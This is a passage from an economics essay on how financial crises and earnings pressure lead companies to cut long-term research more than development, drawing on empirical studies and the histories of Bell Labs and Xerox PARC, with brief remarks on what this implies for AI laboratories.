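Companies that already paid outside partners to do some of their R&D cut their own research more, presumably because they could still get ideas from the partners or use them to build up again later. On these estimates, a half-point difference in the ratio reduced in-house research by about 13% at a company with no outside partners and by about 21% at one that bought a fifth of its R&D elsewhere. The link between partnerships and deeper cuts is only weakly significant, and 13% is still a large cut, so partnerships can't be the main reason companies cut research. But the result is slightly uncomfortable for laboratories that expect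 collaboration to make them safer.

Adjustment costs have another weakness as an explanation. If development is hard to cut, it should hold up against any kind of bad news. Mezzanotti and Simcoe tested this by looking at companies whose rivals got into trouble.

They identified rivals from the previous ten years of patents, scoring the closeness of each pair of companies from 0, for no patent fields in common, to 1, for exactly the same fields. For each company, they then averaged the debt ratios of all the others, weighted by closeness. If a company had just two rivals, one with a closeness of 0.8 and a debt ratio of 1.0 and the other with a closeness of 0.2 and a debt ratio of 0, its rivals' average would be 0.8.

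When this average was one standard deviation higher, meaning a company's rivals were shorter of money, the company's development fell by about 16%, whatever its own debts. Its research showed no detectable change. Companies instead cut research when they were short of money themselves.

This fits Mezzanotti and Simcoe's conjecture that companies protect development in a crisis unless their rivals are also in trouble. Research has little to do with next year's competition, so companies have less reason to protect it and also less reason to cut it in response to a competitor's cuts.

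In a 2023 draft, Mezzanotti and Simcoe said competition was the explanation that best fit all their results. By 2024 they gave more weight to adjustment costs. The result for rivals doesn't prove that competition was at work, because it would also appear if companies in the same technical field had lost the same customers.

Against that, the comparison is within narrow industries, and a shared loss of customers would probably have shown up in research too.

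Spending on research and spending on development diverged most at highly profitable companies. Mezzanotti and Simcoe compared companies by mark-up, roughly the share of each sale left as operating profit. For a half-point difference in the debt ratio, a company with average mark-ups cut research by about 15% and development by about 2%. A company with mark-ups one standard deviation above the average cut research by about 23% and raised development by about 4%. Dominant companies are the ones that can afford central laboratories in good times, but they also have the most valuable products to defend when money runs short.

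The AI share sell-off of 2026 put rivals under pressure at the same time. The 2008 results suggest that companies can cut development more easily in this situation than when only one of them is in trouble, but they give no reason to think that research is any safer from cuts.

### Other companies and other crises

The 2008 study covers large public companies in one country during an extreme year. Smaller companies in calmer times show a similar split. In *Industrial research versus development investment*, Czarnitzki, Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2011) followed 952 companies in Flanders, Belgium, between 1999 and 2007 and found that research spending depended more on a company's available cash than development spending did.

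Czarnitzki and colleagues also looked at government grants. Flanders would pay up to half the cost of a "basic and strategic" research project but no more than a quarter of the cost of development. Companies with research grants spent more on research, and their research depended less on their own cash. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect research with outside money, although companies that win grants may differ from the rest in other ways. The same caution applies to the main result. Unlike the dates when debts came due, how much cash a Flemish company had was not an accident, and a company may be short of cash because its prospects are bad.

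The French study mentioned in the previous section, by Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), covered 13,000 companies from 1994 to 2004 but didn't separate research from development. R&D at credit-constrained companies rose and fell with the business cycle only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. AI developers raise very large sums from investors, so they fit the first description, though those that own data centres have plenty of physical assets.

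*Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* finds the same pattern in Europe during two credit squeezes, in 2008–09 and in the euro-area debt crisis of 2012. Companies that were likely to be short of credit, in industries that depend on outside finance, cut R&D disproportionately. The American result is therefore probably not specific to the United States in 2008.

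Older studies look at cash flow, the money a business brings in after paying its running costs. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen (2009) found that American companies' R&D responds strongly to cash flow, which Mezzanotti and Simcoe take as a sign that outside finance for R&D is hard to get. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales (1997) dispute that kind of inference, arguing that investment can follow cash flow even at companies that could easily borrow. After a good year, a company has more cash, but its managers also have evidence that their products are selling and that better ones would sell too.

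Companies can prepare for a credit squeeze by saving. Brown and Petersen (2015) found that companies managed their cash during the financial crisis largely to limit the damage to R&D. It makes sense to spend savings, or cut something like marketing, before dismissing researchers who are expensive to replace. This is consistent with the finding that financially strong companies got through 2008 without large R&D cuts.

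This seems to conflict with Barlevy's evidence that R&D fell in recessions even at cash-rich companies. Both can be true because cash can replace a missing loan but not lost sales. A laboratory whose parent company has large reserves is therefore safer in a credit crisis than in a long fall in demand.

Savings also run out. *Capital, Ideas, and the Costs of Financial Frictions* describes how established American companies with low net worth invest mainly in physical capital, then turn to innovation as their net worth grows. This suggests that a company whose finances are badly damaged in a crisis might hold back on research for years after lenders start lending again.

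The Great Depression was a far longer and deeper shock, but nobody has comparable figures on how companies divided their R&D spending then, so economists have to use patents, which reflect development more than research. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) found that companies in places with severe bank failures produced fewer and less influential patents. Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti (2023) found that independent inventors suffered most, and that invention moved into large firms. Neither study can show whether those large firms protected their long-term research.

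### Can a shortage of money improve research?

Several economists have found that companies get more out of their R&D when money is tight. In *Less is More*, Almeida, Hsu and Li (2013) measured innovative efficiency by counting patents and citations per dollar of R&D and per employee. The junk-bond market collapsed in 1989, suddenly cutting off funding for companies that had relied on these risky, high-interest bonds. Innovative efficiency at those companies rose by 12% to 27% of the sample average, compared with companies that had no credit rating. Unexpected demands to top up company pension funds had a similar effect.

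Their explanation is that managers with too much money waste some of it. A chief executive may enjoy running a glamorous laboratory, and shareholders can't easily judge whether its projects are good. The efficiency gains were largest at companies with excess cash and few good investment opportunities, and in industries with little competition. At cash-rich companies with easy access to finance, shareholders valued an extra dollar of R&D at less than a dollar.

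This serious argument applies rather well to a central laboratory inside a comfortable monopoly. But patents per dollar can mislead as a measure of success. Suppose a company that spends $100 million on R&D and gets 50 patents cuts $15 million of research and then gets 47. Its patents per $10 million rise from 5.0 to 5.5, although it has invented less and may have lost the work that would have mattered most in ten years. Measuring patents per employee avoids part of this problem, and efficiency rose on that measure too, so the drop in spending is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the ratio.

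In the 2008 figures, a half-point difference in the debt ratio corresponds to a fall of about 8% in R&D, about 3% in patents and 8% or 9% in citations. By this rough comparison, patents per dollar of R&D rose while citations per dollar hardly changed. The exposed companies may have become better at producing patents, but not at producing influential ones.

Almeida and colleagues also found that financially squeezed companies produced a smaller share of exploratory patents, those outside the fields a company already knows. They attribute part of the efficiency gain to this, because companies stopped working in areas where they had no expertise. For anyone concerned with long-horizon research, the finding is closer to a warning, because the work that looks wasteful on this measure includes the kind that central laboratories were set up to do.

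A sudden supply of cash seems to have the opposite effect. In 2004 the American Jobs Creation Act encouraged US multinationals to bring home profits held abroad. *More Cash, Less Innovation* (2020) reports that companies which did so later explored more and produced less valuable patents. This happened only in less competitive industries, at companies with fewer institutional shareholders, and under overconfident chief executives. So extra money is more likely to be wasted when a company is not closely monitored.

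More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Almeida, Fos and colleagues, in *Innovation Under Pressure*, also find efficiency gains. Gredil, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Capital and the Innovative Efficiency of Public Firms*, find that when capital becomes more expensive for a company, it files more successful patents and they attract more citations, even as it reduces spending on staff and equipment. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in citations after 2008. One possible reason is that a company that has to pay more for capital can choose its projects more carefully, while a company with a loan due next month and no lender has to cut whatever it can.

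Audretsch, Drobetz and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about expensive capital. In their study of American public companies from 1977 to 2018, patenting fell when the equity risk premium was high, and it fell less at companies with financial slack. The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. When it rises, companies require a higher expected return before they approve a project.

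But companies doing exploratory research suffered less than companies refining what they already had. One would expect the opposite if companies were simply discounting distant returns more heavily. The finding fits better with Schumpeter's idea that bad times are good for exploring, and with a theoretical model described in SUERF's *Innovation industry equilibrium and discount rates*, in which high discount rates favour exploration.

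However, the finding is about exploratory companies, which may not be the ones where exploration is easiest to cut. A large manufacturer can close a laboratory and go on selling its existing products, but a small biotechnology firm whose only asset is an unproven drug has nothing else to sell. Life-science and chemical companies may have made comparatively small cuts in 2008 for a similar reason, since much of what they will sell in the future depends directly on research. The evidence from 2008 is a better guide than this finding for companies where research is a sideline that the rest of the business can do without for several years.

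## What managers say and do when profits disappoint

The companies that cut research in 2008 had loans to repay and couldn't easily borrow more. A company with billions in the bank can still come under pressure to cut research, because its share price may fall if it reports less profit than investors expected. It can pay its researchers from savings, but their salaries still reduce its profit. This may partly explain Barlevy's finding that R&D fell in recessions even at cash-rich companies.

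### Why research is an easy target

Under US accounting rules, a company subtracts R&D spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of a new machine over the years it expects to use it. So, as Terry (2023) notes in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, a cut to R&D raises this year's profit much more than an equal cut to equipment.

Suppose investors expect a profit of $100 million and the company is heading for $98 million, a miss of 2%. Terry finds that R&D equals about 60% of profit at a typical listed company, so assume this one spends $60 million a year on it. Ignoring tax, the company can close the gap by cutting R&D by $2 million, or 3.3%. To close it by cancelling orders for machines that last ten years, it would have to cancel $20 million of orders.

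The cut is harder to absorb if the company notices the problem late. With three months of the year left, it has only $15 million of R&D still to spend, and a $2 million cut takes 13% of that. Research gets about a fifth of a typical R&D budget, or roughly $3 million of what is left. If managers protect development completely, research loses nearly two-thirds of its money for the quarter.

Investors will see that R&D spending was $58 million instead of $60 million, but not which experiments the company dropped. The company also may not have to lay anyone off, since materials, equipment and facilities made up about 40% of American companies' R&D budgets in 2008.

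### What executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), and interviewed 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). In one question, they asked what the executive's own company might do within the accounting rules if, near the end of a quarter, it "might come in below the desired earnings target".

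Of the roughly 300 executives who answered the survey, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change an accounting assumption. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made executives less willing to change accounting assumptions, or to admit that they would. One CFO pointed out that auditors can challenge an accounting policy but can't readily challenge a decision to spend less.

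The 80% figure exaggerates the threat to research because the question gave "R&D, advertising, maintenance, etc." as examples of discretionary spending, so an executive who would cut only advertising would also have agreed. But the inclusion of maintenance is striking, since a protective function might seem safer from cuts than a laboratory.

Technology companies were more willing than others to cut discretionary spending (90%) and to delay projects (72%). Unprofitable companies were also more willing to delay projects than profitable ones (71% versus 51%). Being private didn't seem to protect discretionary spending, since 86% of the private companies that answered would cut it. Many of them said they cared about profit targets because of conditions on their loans.

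In another question, the executives had to imagine a project that would return 16% a year at a company that paid 12% for its capital, so it was clearly worth doing. Starting the project would reduce the quarter's earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) by 10 cents. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 per share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average chance of going ahead |
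|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but the share of executives who were certain to go ahead with it fell from 45% to 18% when it would make the company miss the forecast.

Only 12% of executives were more willing to start the project in the last row's case than in the one before it. This surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected executives to feel freer once the forecast was out of reach. Companies that have already disappointed investors badly don't seem to treat the disappointment as a chance to invest for the long term.

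In the interviews, one CFO compared a missed forecast to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are hundreds more behind the wall. Investors expect a well-run company to be able to find a few extra cents of earnings per share, so they take a small miss as a sign of serious trouble. Another CFO said that companies catch up on postponed spending when the economy recovers and investors are less likely to notice. This is reasonable for software purchases but works badly for a research group if its members have found other jobs by then.

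Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and their answers may not match what they do. Graham and colleagues suspect their figures are too low, since few managers like to admit destroying value. Executives may also have exaggerated their toughness or repeated what they learned in business school.

In late 2008, during a crisis, Campello, Graham and Harvey surveyed 1,050 CFOs in 39 countries, 574 of them in the United States, about their companies' actual plans for *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints* (2009). They counted a company as constrained only if its CFO said its operations were "very affected" by difficulties in getting credit, rather than "somewhat affected" or "not affected".

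Financially constrained American companies planned to cut technology spending by 22% over the next year, marketing by 33%, staff by 11% and capital investment by 9%. Other companies planned to cut staff by about 3% and capital investment by less than 1%. When Campello and colleagues matched constrained companies with similar unconstrained ones, the constrained companies planned technology cuts that were 11 percentage points deeper, compared with a gap of 5 points before the crisis. They also found that 86% of constrained companies had passed up attractive investments during the crisis, against 44% of the rest.

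It isn't clear how much of this "technology spending" was research. Campello and colleagues' April 2009 draft describes the same 22% cut as a cut in "R&D spending", as does the University of Illinois News Bureau's press release, *Slash in corporate investment creating long-term problems*. Later versions of the paper say "technology", which could include office computers.

Campello predicted in the press release that actual cuts would be about twice as deep as planned, because CFOs tend to be optimistic, but this looks wrong for R&D. The average American company in the survey planned to cut this item by more than 10%, but US business R&D fell by 5.4% in 2009. Large companies dominate the national total, but they planned deeper cuts than small ones, so size doesn't explain the gap. Either companies cut less than they had planned, or much of the planned cut was to spending other than R&D.

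### What companies do near a profit target

In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, Bushee (1998) studied companies from 1983 to 1994 whose profit was about to fall slightly below the previous year's, by an amount they could make up by cutting R&D. Companies were less likely to cut R&D if institutions such as pension funds and investment firms owned a large part of their shares. Bushee's explanation is that professional investors can tell when a company has raised its profit by cutting useful research.

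The effect reversed when a very large share of the owners were "transient" institutions, which hold small stakes in many companies and trade them quickly. *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (Bushee, 2004) gives the example of Numeric Investors, which in 2001 sold about 74% of its portfolio every quarter and held an average stake of 0.4% in a company. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, sold 0.6% a quarter and held an average stake of 10.9%. Transient investors made up 31% of institutions between 1983 and 2002.

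Managers have some reason to fear transient institutions. Bin Ke and Kathy Petroni found that these investors buy heavily while a company's profits keep rising, then start selling up to three months before it announces a fall. Other institutions mostly keep their shares.

But fast traders may prefer the kind of company that cuts R&D anyway. *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2019) summarises, partly avoids this problem by studying companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American firms. Some gained many more short-term shareholders than others when they joined. Those that gained more cut long-term investment and reported higher profits. Their share prices rose, then gradually fell back as investors worked out where the extra profit had come from.

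Terry compared companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them, using data on about 1,500 large American firms from 1990 to 2018. A tiny difference in profit is mostly luck, so the two groups should look much the same unless companies adjusted spending to hit the forecast. R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower at the companies that just met their forecasts, and their growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as one would expect if managers chose the cuts that raised profit fastest.

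Terry warns that these figures don't measure the effect of meeting a forecast. They are better read as a sign that some companies cut R&D to meet it. Executives had a lot to gain from doing so. Pay for chief executives and CFOs was 3.6% higher at companies that just met the forecast, and their chance of leaving within a year was 2.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.3%. Share returns around the announcement were 4.4% higher.

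### What changes when a company goes public

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their research might become less original afterwards even if they had stayed private. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this by comparing companies that went public with companies that applied to but withdrew and stayed private. The sample had nearly 2,000 companies, according to a 2013 summary by Stanford GSB, Bernstein's business school.

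Because the companies that withdrew might have been weaker, Bernstein compared companies that had applied in the same year but faced different market conditions afterwards. A company is much more likely to call off its listing if the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, drops in the two months after the company applies. Such a drop has little to do with the quality of one company's research. As a check, Bernstein looked at Nasdaq movements outside those two months and found that they had no effect on later innovation.

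Going public reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40% over five years, measured by how often later patents cited them, but didn't change the number of patents. Companies seem to have put their inventors on safer projects, a change that wouldn't show up in the R&D budget or the patent count.

Inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave after their company went public, according to Jonathan Dworin's summary for SSTI. If ten in a hundred would have left anyway, that makes about twelve. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies hired new inventors and bought other firms, and purchased patents grew to almost a third of their portfolios. The purchased patents were better than those the companies produced themselves.

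Bernstein finds some evidence that managers of listed companies avoid risky projects because a failure could damage their careers. Companies may also use the money from the listing to sell what they have already invented, and early employees may leave because their shares have made them rich. Such departures could happen at an AI company that goes public, even if its research budgets keep growing.

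### The case for pressure

Terry argues that pressure to meet forecasts can be good for shareholders if managers would otherwise overspend on research for their own enjoyment, as *Less is More* also suggested. In Terry's model, a manager who considers spending one more dollar on R&D sees a cost of

1 − φ + θ × f

Here φ is the manager's private enjoyment of that dollar of research, θ is the penalty for missing the profit forecast, and f is how much the extra dollar raises the chance of a miss. The company does best when the manager treats a dollar of research as costing exactly one dollar, which happens when θ × f equals φ. Suppose the manager gets 10 cents of enjoyment from each dollar, and every extra $1 million of R&D raises the chance of a miss by 2 percentage points. The right penalty is then one the manager minds as much as a $5 million loss in the company's value.

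Using data from real companies, Terry estimates that this discipline raises the average company's value by about 1%. It also slows US economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, because when a company cuts R&D, other companies can't learn from it. Cuts to AI safety research could have a similar effect if much of its benefit goes to people outside the company that funds it.

The argument holds only if managers want too much research. That may be true of a chief executive with a glamorous laboratory, but not of the division heads who resent paying for it.

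Investors may also value research more than managers think. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023) argues that even fast traders can help, because their trading builds the expected value of innovation into the share price. Mariassunta Giannetti and Xiaoyun Yu (2021) found that short-term institutional investors improved product innovation, particularly in competitive industries. But the danger illustrated by the Russell 2000 companies remains. If investors take a few years to notice that a company has cut useful research, its managers may have been paid and its researchers may have left by then.

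The best evidence that pressure improves research comes from Almeida and colleagues in *Innovation Under Pressure*. They studied companies that could reach an earnings-per-share target by buying back their own shares. A company with a profit of $99.5 million and 50 million shares earns $1.99 per share. Buying back 250,000 shares raises that to $2.00, but at $30 a share the company has to find $7.5 million to do it.

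Almeida and colleagues compared companies that would have narrowly missed the target without a buyback with companies that would have narrowly met it anyway. The first group spent less on R&D on average, yet its new patents attracted more citations. Only companies with a poor record of turning R&D into patents tended to cut spending. Those with a good record kept spending and reorganised their work, and they accounted for the improvement in citations. Companies in the first group also filed a larger share of their patents in fields new to them, whereas the companies in *Less is More* explored less when money was short.

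This study seriously challenges the idea that earnings pressure always harms research, and its design is stronger than a simple comparison of companies that hit and missed their forecasts. However, the gains were concentrated in industries with short innovation cycles, such as disk drives, where a company can redirect its researchers fairly quickly. The study is much weaker evidence about industries such as pharmaceuticals, where projects take many years.

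## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

Bell Labs and Xerox PARC are the standard examples of great corporate laboratories ruined by economic downturns, but their histories fit that description poorly. Bell Labs, the laboratory of a telephone monopoly, went through twelve recessions between 1925 and 1984 and grew to about 25,000 people. Its long decline came after a court settlement broke up the monopoly. Xerox opened PARC during a recession in 1970 and gave it away in 2023, while the economy was growing.

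### A laboratory paid for through telephone bills

AT&T and its subsidiaries (the Bell System) provided more than 85% of American local telephone service in the 1970s and made 82% of the equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Bell Labs designed the equipment, a subsidiary called Western Electric manufactured it, and the local Bell companies bought it.

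In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, used figures for 1982 to work out who had paid for this research.

| Who paid Bell Labs | Share of its budget | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 54% | Design and development of its products |
| AT&T head office | 32% | Research and systems engineering |
| Local Bell companies | 11% | Computer information systems |
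| Western Electric | 3% | Products for government contracts |

Only about 10% of Bell Labs' resources went to research, which OTA defined as projects with no specific short-term benefit. Most of the research money came from a levy on the local telephone companies, which paid AT&T up to 2.5% of their revenue for central services. About 30% of the levy went to research, or up to about 15 cents of a $20 telephone bill. The local companies had little say in how AT&T spent the money, and they couldn't withdraw.

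People seldom give up their telephone in a recession, so the levy brought in a fairly steady sum. State regulators had approved it, and customers paid for it in their bills. Bell Labs' research was therefore closer to a running cost of the telephone network than to something AT&T funded from surplus profit. Regulation may even have rewarded the spending. In a comment printed with Noll (2003), in *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication*, the mathematician Rob Calderbank argues that AT&T had a guaranteed return on its investment, so it earned more by investing more.

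Bell Labs grew from about 15,000 employees in the late 1960s to about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when its annual budget was $2 billion (Gertner 2026, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*). During that period there were four recessions, and the Labs lost nearly all their military work, which fell from 30% of their income in 1971 to 2% in 1976, according to OTA. Just before AT&T's break-up, research accounted for about 1,200 of the staff and $300 million a year.

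Gertner also describes how Mervin Kelly, a manager and later president of the Labs, toured the country during the Great Depression making offers to brilliant young scientists whom few universities or companies could afford to hire. The recruits later worked on the transistor, the solar cell and the first communications satellite. The hiring is a good example of what Schumpeter's followers expect a company to do in a slump, but it depended on a parent company with a secure income. The timing also helped. William Shockley, the most famous of the recruits, joined in 1936, three years after the economy had hit bottom.

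### The break-up of 1984

In the summer of 1974 William Baker, the president of Bell Labs, told a Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories", as Physics Today reported in 1976. The Justice Department sued AT&T that November for shutting competitors out of its network. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and they separated on 1 January 1984. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the government's negotiators knew basic research might suffer but expected competition to produce enough progress elsewhere to make up for it.

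The levy ended with the break-up. AT&T then charged each of its remaining businesses for research according to its revenue and number of employees, so no single business controlled the laboratory. But the money depended on a yearly decision by head office, which had much less to draw on because AT&T's assets had fallen from about $150 billion to $34 billion.

Bell Labs shrank from about 25,000 people to 18,000, mostly through transfers. About 4,000 people moved to an AT&T subsidiary that sold equipment and information services, and 3,000 moved to Bellcore, a new laboratory that the local telephone companies owned jointly.

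AT&T did cut some research, and OTA named regulatory economics and social psychology as fields that were cut. Arno Penzias, the vice president for research, told a seminar in April 1984 that AT&T needed fewer economists who studied regulation now that it had given up most of its regulated business, according to notes in MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's *Research at Bell* (1984). Meanwhile, AT&T went on paying an astronomer to observe distant galaxies and another scientist to study ants in Brazil, according to *Inside Bell Labs* (Begley, 1988), although both subjects had less obvious business uses than regulatory economics once had.

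For about ten years Baker's prediction looked wrong. *Bell system R&D activities* (Noll, 1987) found no major change in staff or funding as a result of the break-up. *Fortune* reported in 1989 (quoted in Watzinger and Schnitzer) that AT&T's R&D budget had grown from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, well ahead of inflation. It also reported that basic research still got about 10% of the Labs' budget. The number of researchers across all the successor companies rose from 1,200 in 1981 to about 1,920 in 1997, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

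But AT&T had lost its captive customers. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that the local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. AT&T's share of the office switchboard market had already fallen from 100% in 1976, when customers gained the right to buy from other manufacturers, to 24% in 1984. Western Electric's small digital switchboards cost about 75% more to make than those of its lowest-cost rival.

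The National Research Council traces the first reductions in long-term research to this new competition. These reductions wouldn't necessarily show up in headcounts. In 2003, research leaders met at Columbia University, most of whom had worked at Bell Labs or one of its offshoots. They agreed that there were about as many researchers as before the break-up, but that the researchers' work had become more short-term. Bernstein found a similar hidden shift at companies that went public.

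### Lucent and the telecom crash

Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) mentions that research thinned somewhat in the early 1990s, when AT&T's markets were weak. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that about 1,500 scientists were still doing basic research at Bell Labs in September 1995. AT&T was about to split itself up again, this time by choice, and analysts told the newspaper they expected no further cuts at the laboratory.

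In 1996 the new equipment company, Lucent, took the Bell Labs name and about three-quarters of the researchers, and the rest formed AT&T Labs. Lucent put its headquarters inside the laboratory and, as MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* describes, featured it in the company slogan. More people left at the split, but research in the physical sciences then recovered. Lucent had many competitors, so evidently a boom, and not only a monopoly, could pay for long-horizon research, at least while it lasted.

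Lucent spent roughly 1% of its revenue on Bell Labs research, which the National Research Council thought might be best practice for a large equipment maker. That protected research from other departments that wanted the money, but not from the crash. Telephone companies had built far more capacity than they needed and stopped buying equipment. Lucent's revenue fell from $21.3 billion in the 2001 financial year to $12.3 billion in 2002, according to Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002). At 1% of revenue, research funding would have fallen from $213 million to $123 million. The company lost $28 billion over the two years.

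By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999. At least part of the drop came from spin-offs and sales of businesses. Lucent was spinning off Agere, a maker of chips and optical components, with 275 former Bell Labs scientists, and a theorist at the Labs estimated that the sale of Lucent's optical-fibre business took another 50 people. Together they would account for about half of the drop. Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of the 275.

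Over the next year, the continuing cuts seem to have fallen less heavily on research than on the rest of R&D. Lucent cut total R&D spending by 34% in the 2002 financial year and had 500 people in "core" research that December, according to the Associated Press' *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. If this is the same group that numbered 600 a year earlier, it shrank by about 17%. The two counts may use different definitions, so this is only a hint. In 2008, by contrast, research bore most of the cuts. One possible reason for the difference is that in 2002 Lucent's rivals were also in trouble and its customers had little appetite for new products. Lucent had shelved one of the Labs' proudest recent inventions, a router that steered light with 256 tiny mirrors, because hardly anyone was buying.

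Lucent appointed "relationship managers" to coordinate the remaining researchers' projects with its product divisions, and managers now justified atomic physics by its possible value to communications. Some scientists told the Associated Press that the closer ties to the business gave the Labs a focus it had needed.

### The end of basic physics

Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in December 2006. Alcatel-Lucent planned to cut about 10% of its 88,000 jobs over three years, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007). A Bell Labs director told the magazine that research "scales with revenue", so a bigger parent ought to help.

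In early 2008 the company disbanded Bell Labs' materials science group and its silicon foundry, which made experimental chips for researchers. By August only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). In the late 1970s the Labs had employed 300 to 400 people in the physical sciences.

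A former researcher told Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, how management's demands had changed over four decades. For thirty years management wanted good physics, then physics that might help the company, and finally work that somebody outside would fund. Bell Labs' vice president of research denied that fundamental work had ended, and said that about 20% of a research staff of 850 were doing "undirected research". That would be around 170 people, but few of them were physicists working on physics.

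Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016 and still runs Bell Labs as its research arm. In 2023 it announced that Bell Labs would move from Murray Hill, New Jersey, its main site since the 1940s, to a new building in New Brunswick.

### PARC at Xerox

In 1969 Peter McColough, Xerox's chief executive, asked his head of research to build a laboratory that would help the company grow from a copier company into the leading supplier of information products. PARC opened in July 1970, seven months into a recession. Xerox could afford the laboratory because its patents gave it nearly the whole market for plain-paper copiers, and because it leased most of the machines and charged customers for each copy.

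PARC survived the recession of 1973–75, which fell during its most inventive years. Its researchers had built a laser printer and the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and they were connecting Altos with a network called Ethernet. In 1975 Xerox closed its mainframe computer business, which it had bought six years earlier for more than $900 million, but it kept PARC. Closing that business left Xerox with fewer people who knew how to sell computers.

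Xerox began to lose its market power in the same year. To settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, it agreed to license its copier patents to competitors. Canon, Ricoh and other Japanese manufacturers then took much of the market with smaller, cheaper machines.

Many of PARC's best-known researchers left over the next few years. Robert Metcalfe left in 1979 to found 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment. Charles Simonyi joined Microsoft in 1981, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe in 1982. Robert Taylor, who ran the computer science laboratory, resigned in 1983 after a dispute with PARC's director, and much of the laboratory followed Taylor to Digital Equipment Corporation. They had found companies or investors keener than Xerox to turn their work into products, and none of them lost a job to a budget cut.

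The next threat to PARC was a crisis at Xerox itself. A badly handled reorganisation of the sales force, tougher competition in digital printing and an investigation into the company's accounts cut its share price by more than 90% between mid-1999 and the end of 2000. Xerox drew down its entire $7 billion credit line and started looking for outside investors in PARC. In January 2002 it made PARC a separate company, which it still owned but which also had to find other clients.

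PARC spent the next two decades working for Xerox, other companies and government agencies. In April 2023, Xerox donated it to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, under an agreement that lets Xerox keep buying research there. Xerox's annual revenue had fallen from almost $19 billion in 2000 to about $7 billion, largely because offices were printing less. A donation brings in no cash, so Xerox probably cared more about no longer having to run PARC than about raising money.

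### Recessions, market power and the dates of the cuts

The table sets the main losses beside the official US recession dates and the state of the parent company.

| Loss | Nearest recession | Parent's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1984: Bell Labs loses its levy and 7,000 staff | Ended November 1982 | Settlement ends AT&T's local monopoly |
| Early 1990s: AT&T thins out research | July 1990 to March 1991 | New competition in calls and equipment |
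| 1996: AT&T and Lucent divide Bell Labs | Ended March 1991 | AT&T chooses to stop making equipment |
| 1999–2002: research staff halves | March to November 2001 | Lucent's share price falls from early 2000, then its sales |
| 2008: most basic physics ends | December 2007 to June 2009 | Merged company is already cutting jobs |
| 1979–83: leading researchers leave PARC | January to July 1980; July 1981 to November 1982 | Rivals take much of the copier market |
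| 2002: PARC becomes a separate company | March to November 2001 | Xerox has been in crisis since 2000 |
| 2023: Xerox gives PARC away | Ended April 2020 | Demand for printing is in long decline |

Five of the eight losses overlapped with a recession or came just after one. The United States was in recession for about an eighth of the time between 1970 and 2023, so five is probably more than chance would produce, even though several of the losses were spread over years and so were more likely to overlap with a recession.

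But most of those five fit a recession less well when examined closely. Lucent and Xerox were both in serious trouble in 2000, before the 2001 recession began. Alcatel-Lucent had announced its job cuts by February 2007, and its physicists had gone before the financial crisis reached its worst in September 2008. A shortage of money didn't push out the researchers who left PARC around 1980. The thinning at Bell Labs in the early 1990s fits a recession best, and it was the smallest loss in the table.

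Market power fits the long-term trend much better. Neither laboratory regained what it had lost, except for a few years at Bell Labs under Lucent, as we would expect if the income that paid for the research had permanently disappeared. The astronomer Anthony Tyson told Physics Today in 2007 that Bell Labs produced its science because a monopoly owned it, and that it had been in decline since the break-up.

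The loss of a monopoly doesn't predict the dates of the cuts very well either. Bell Labs' research held up for about a decade after 1984, and PARC stayed inside Xerox for 27 years after Xerox agreed to share its patents. Habit, prestige and remaining profits seem to sustain laboratories for a long time. In 1985, OTA predicted that half a century of reliance on in-house technology wouldn't disappear quickly.

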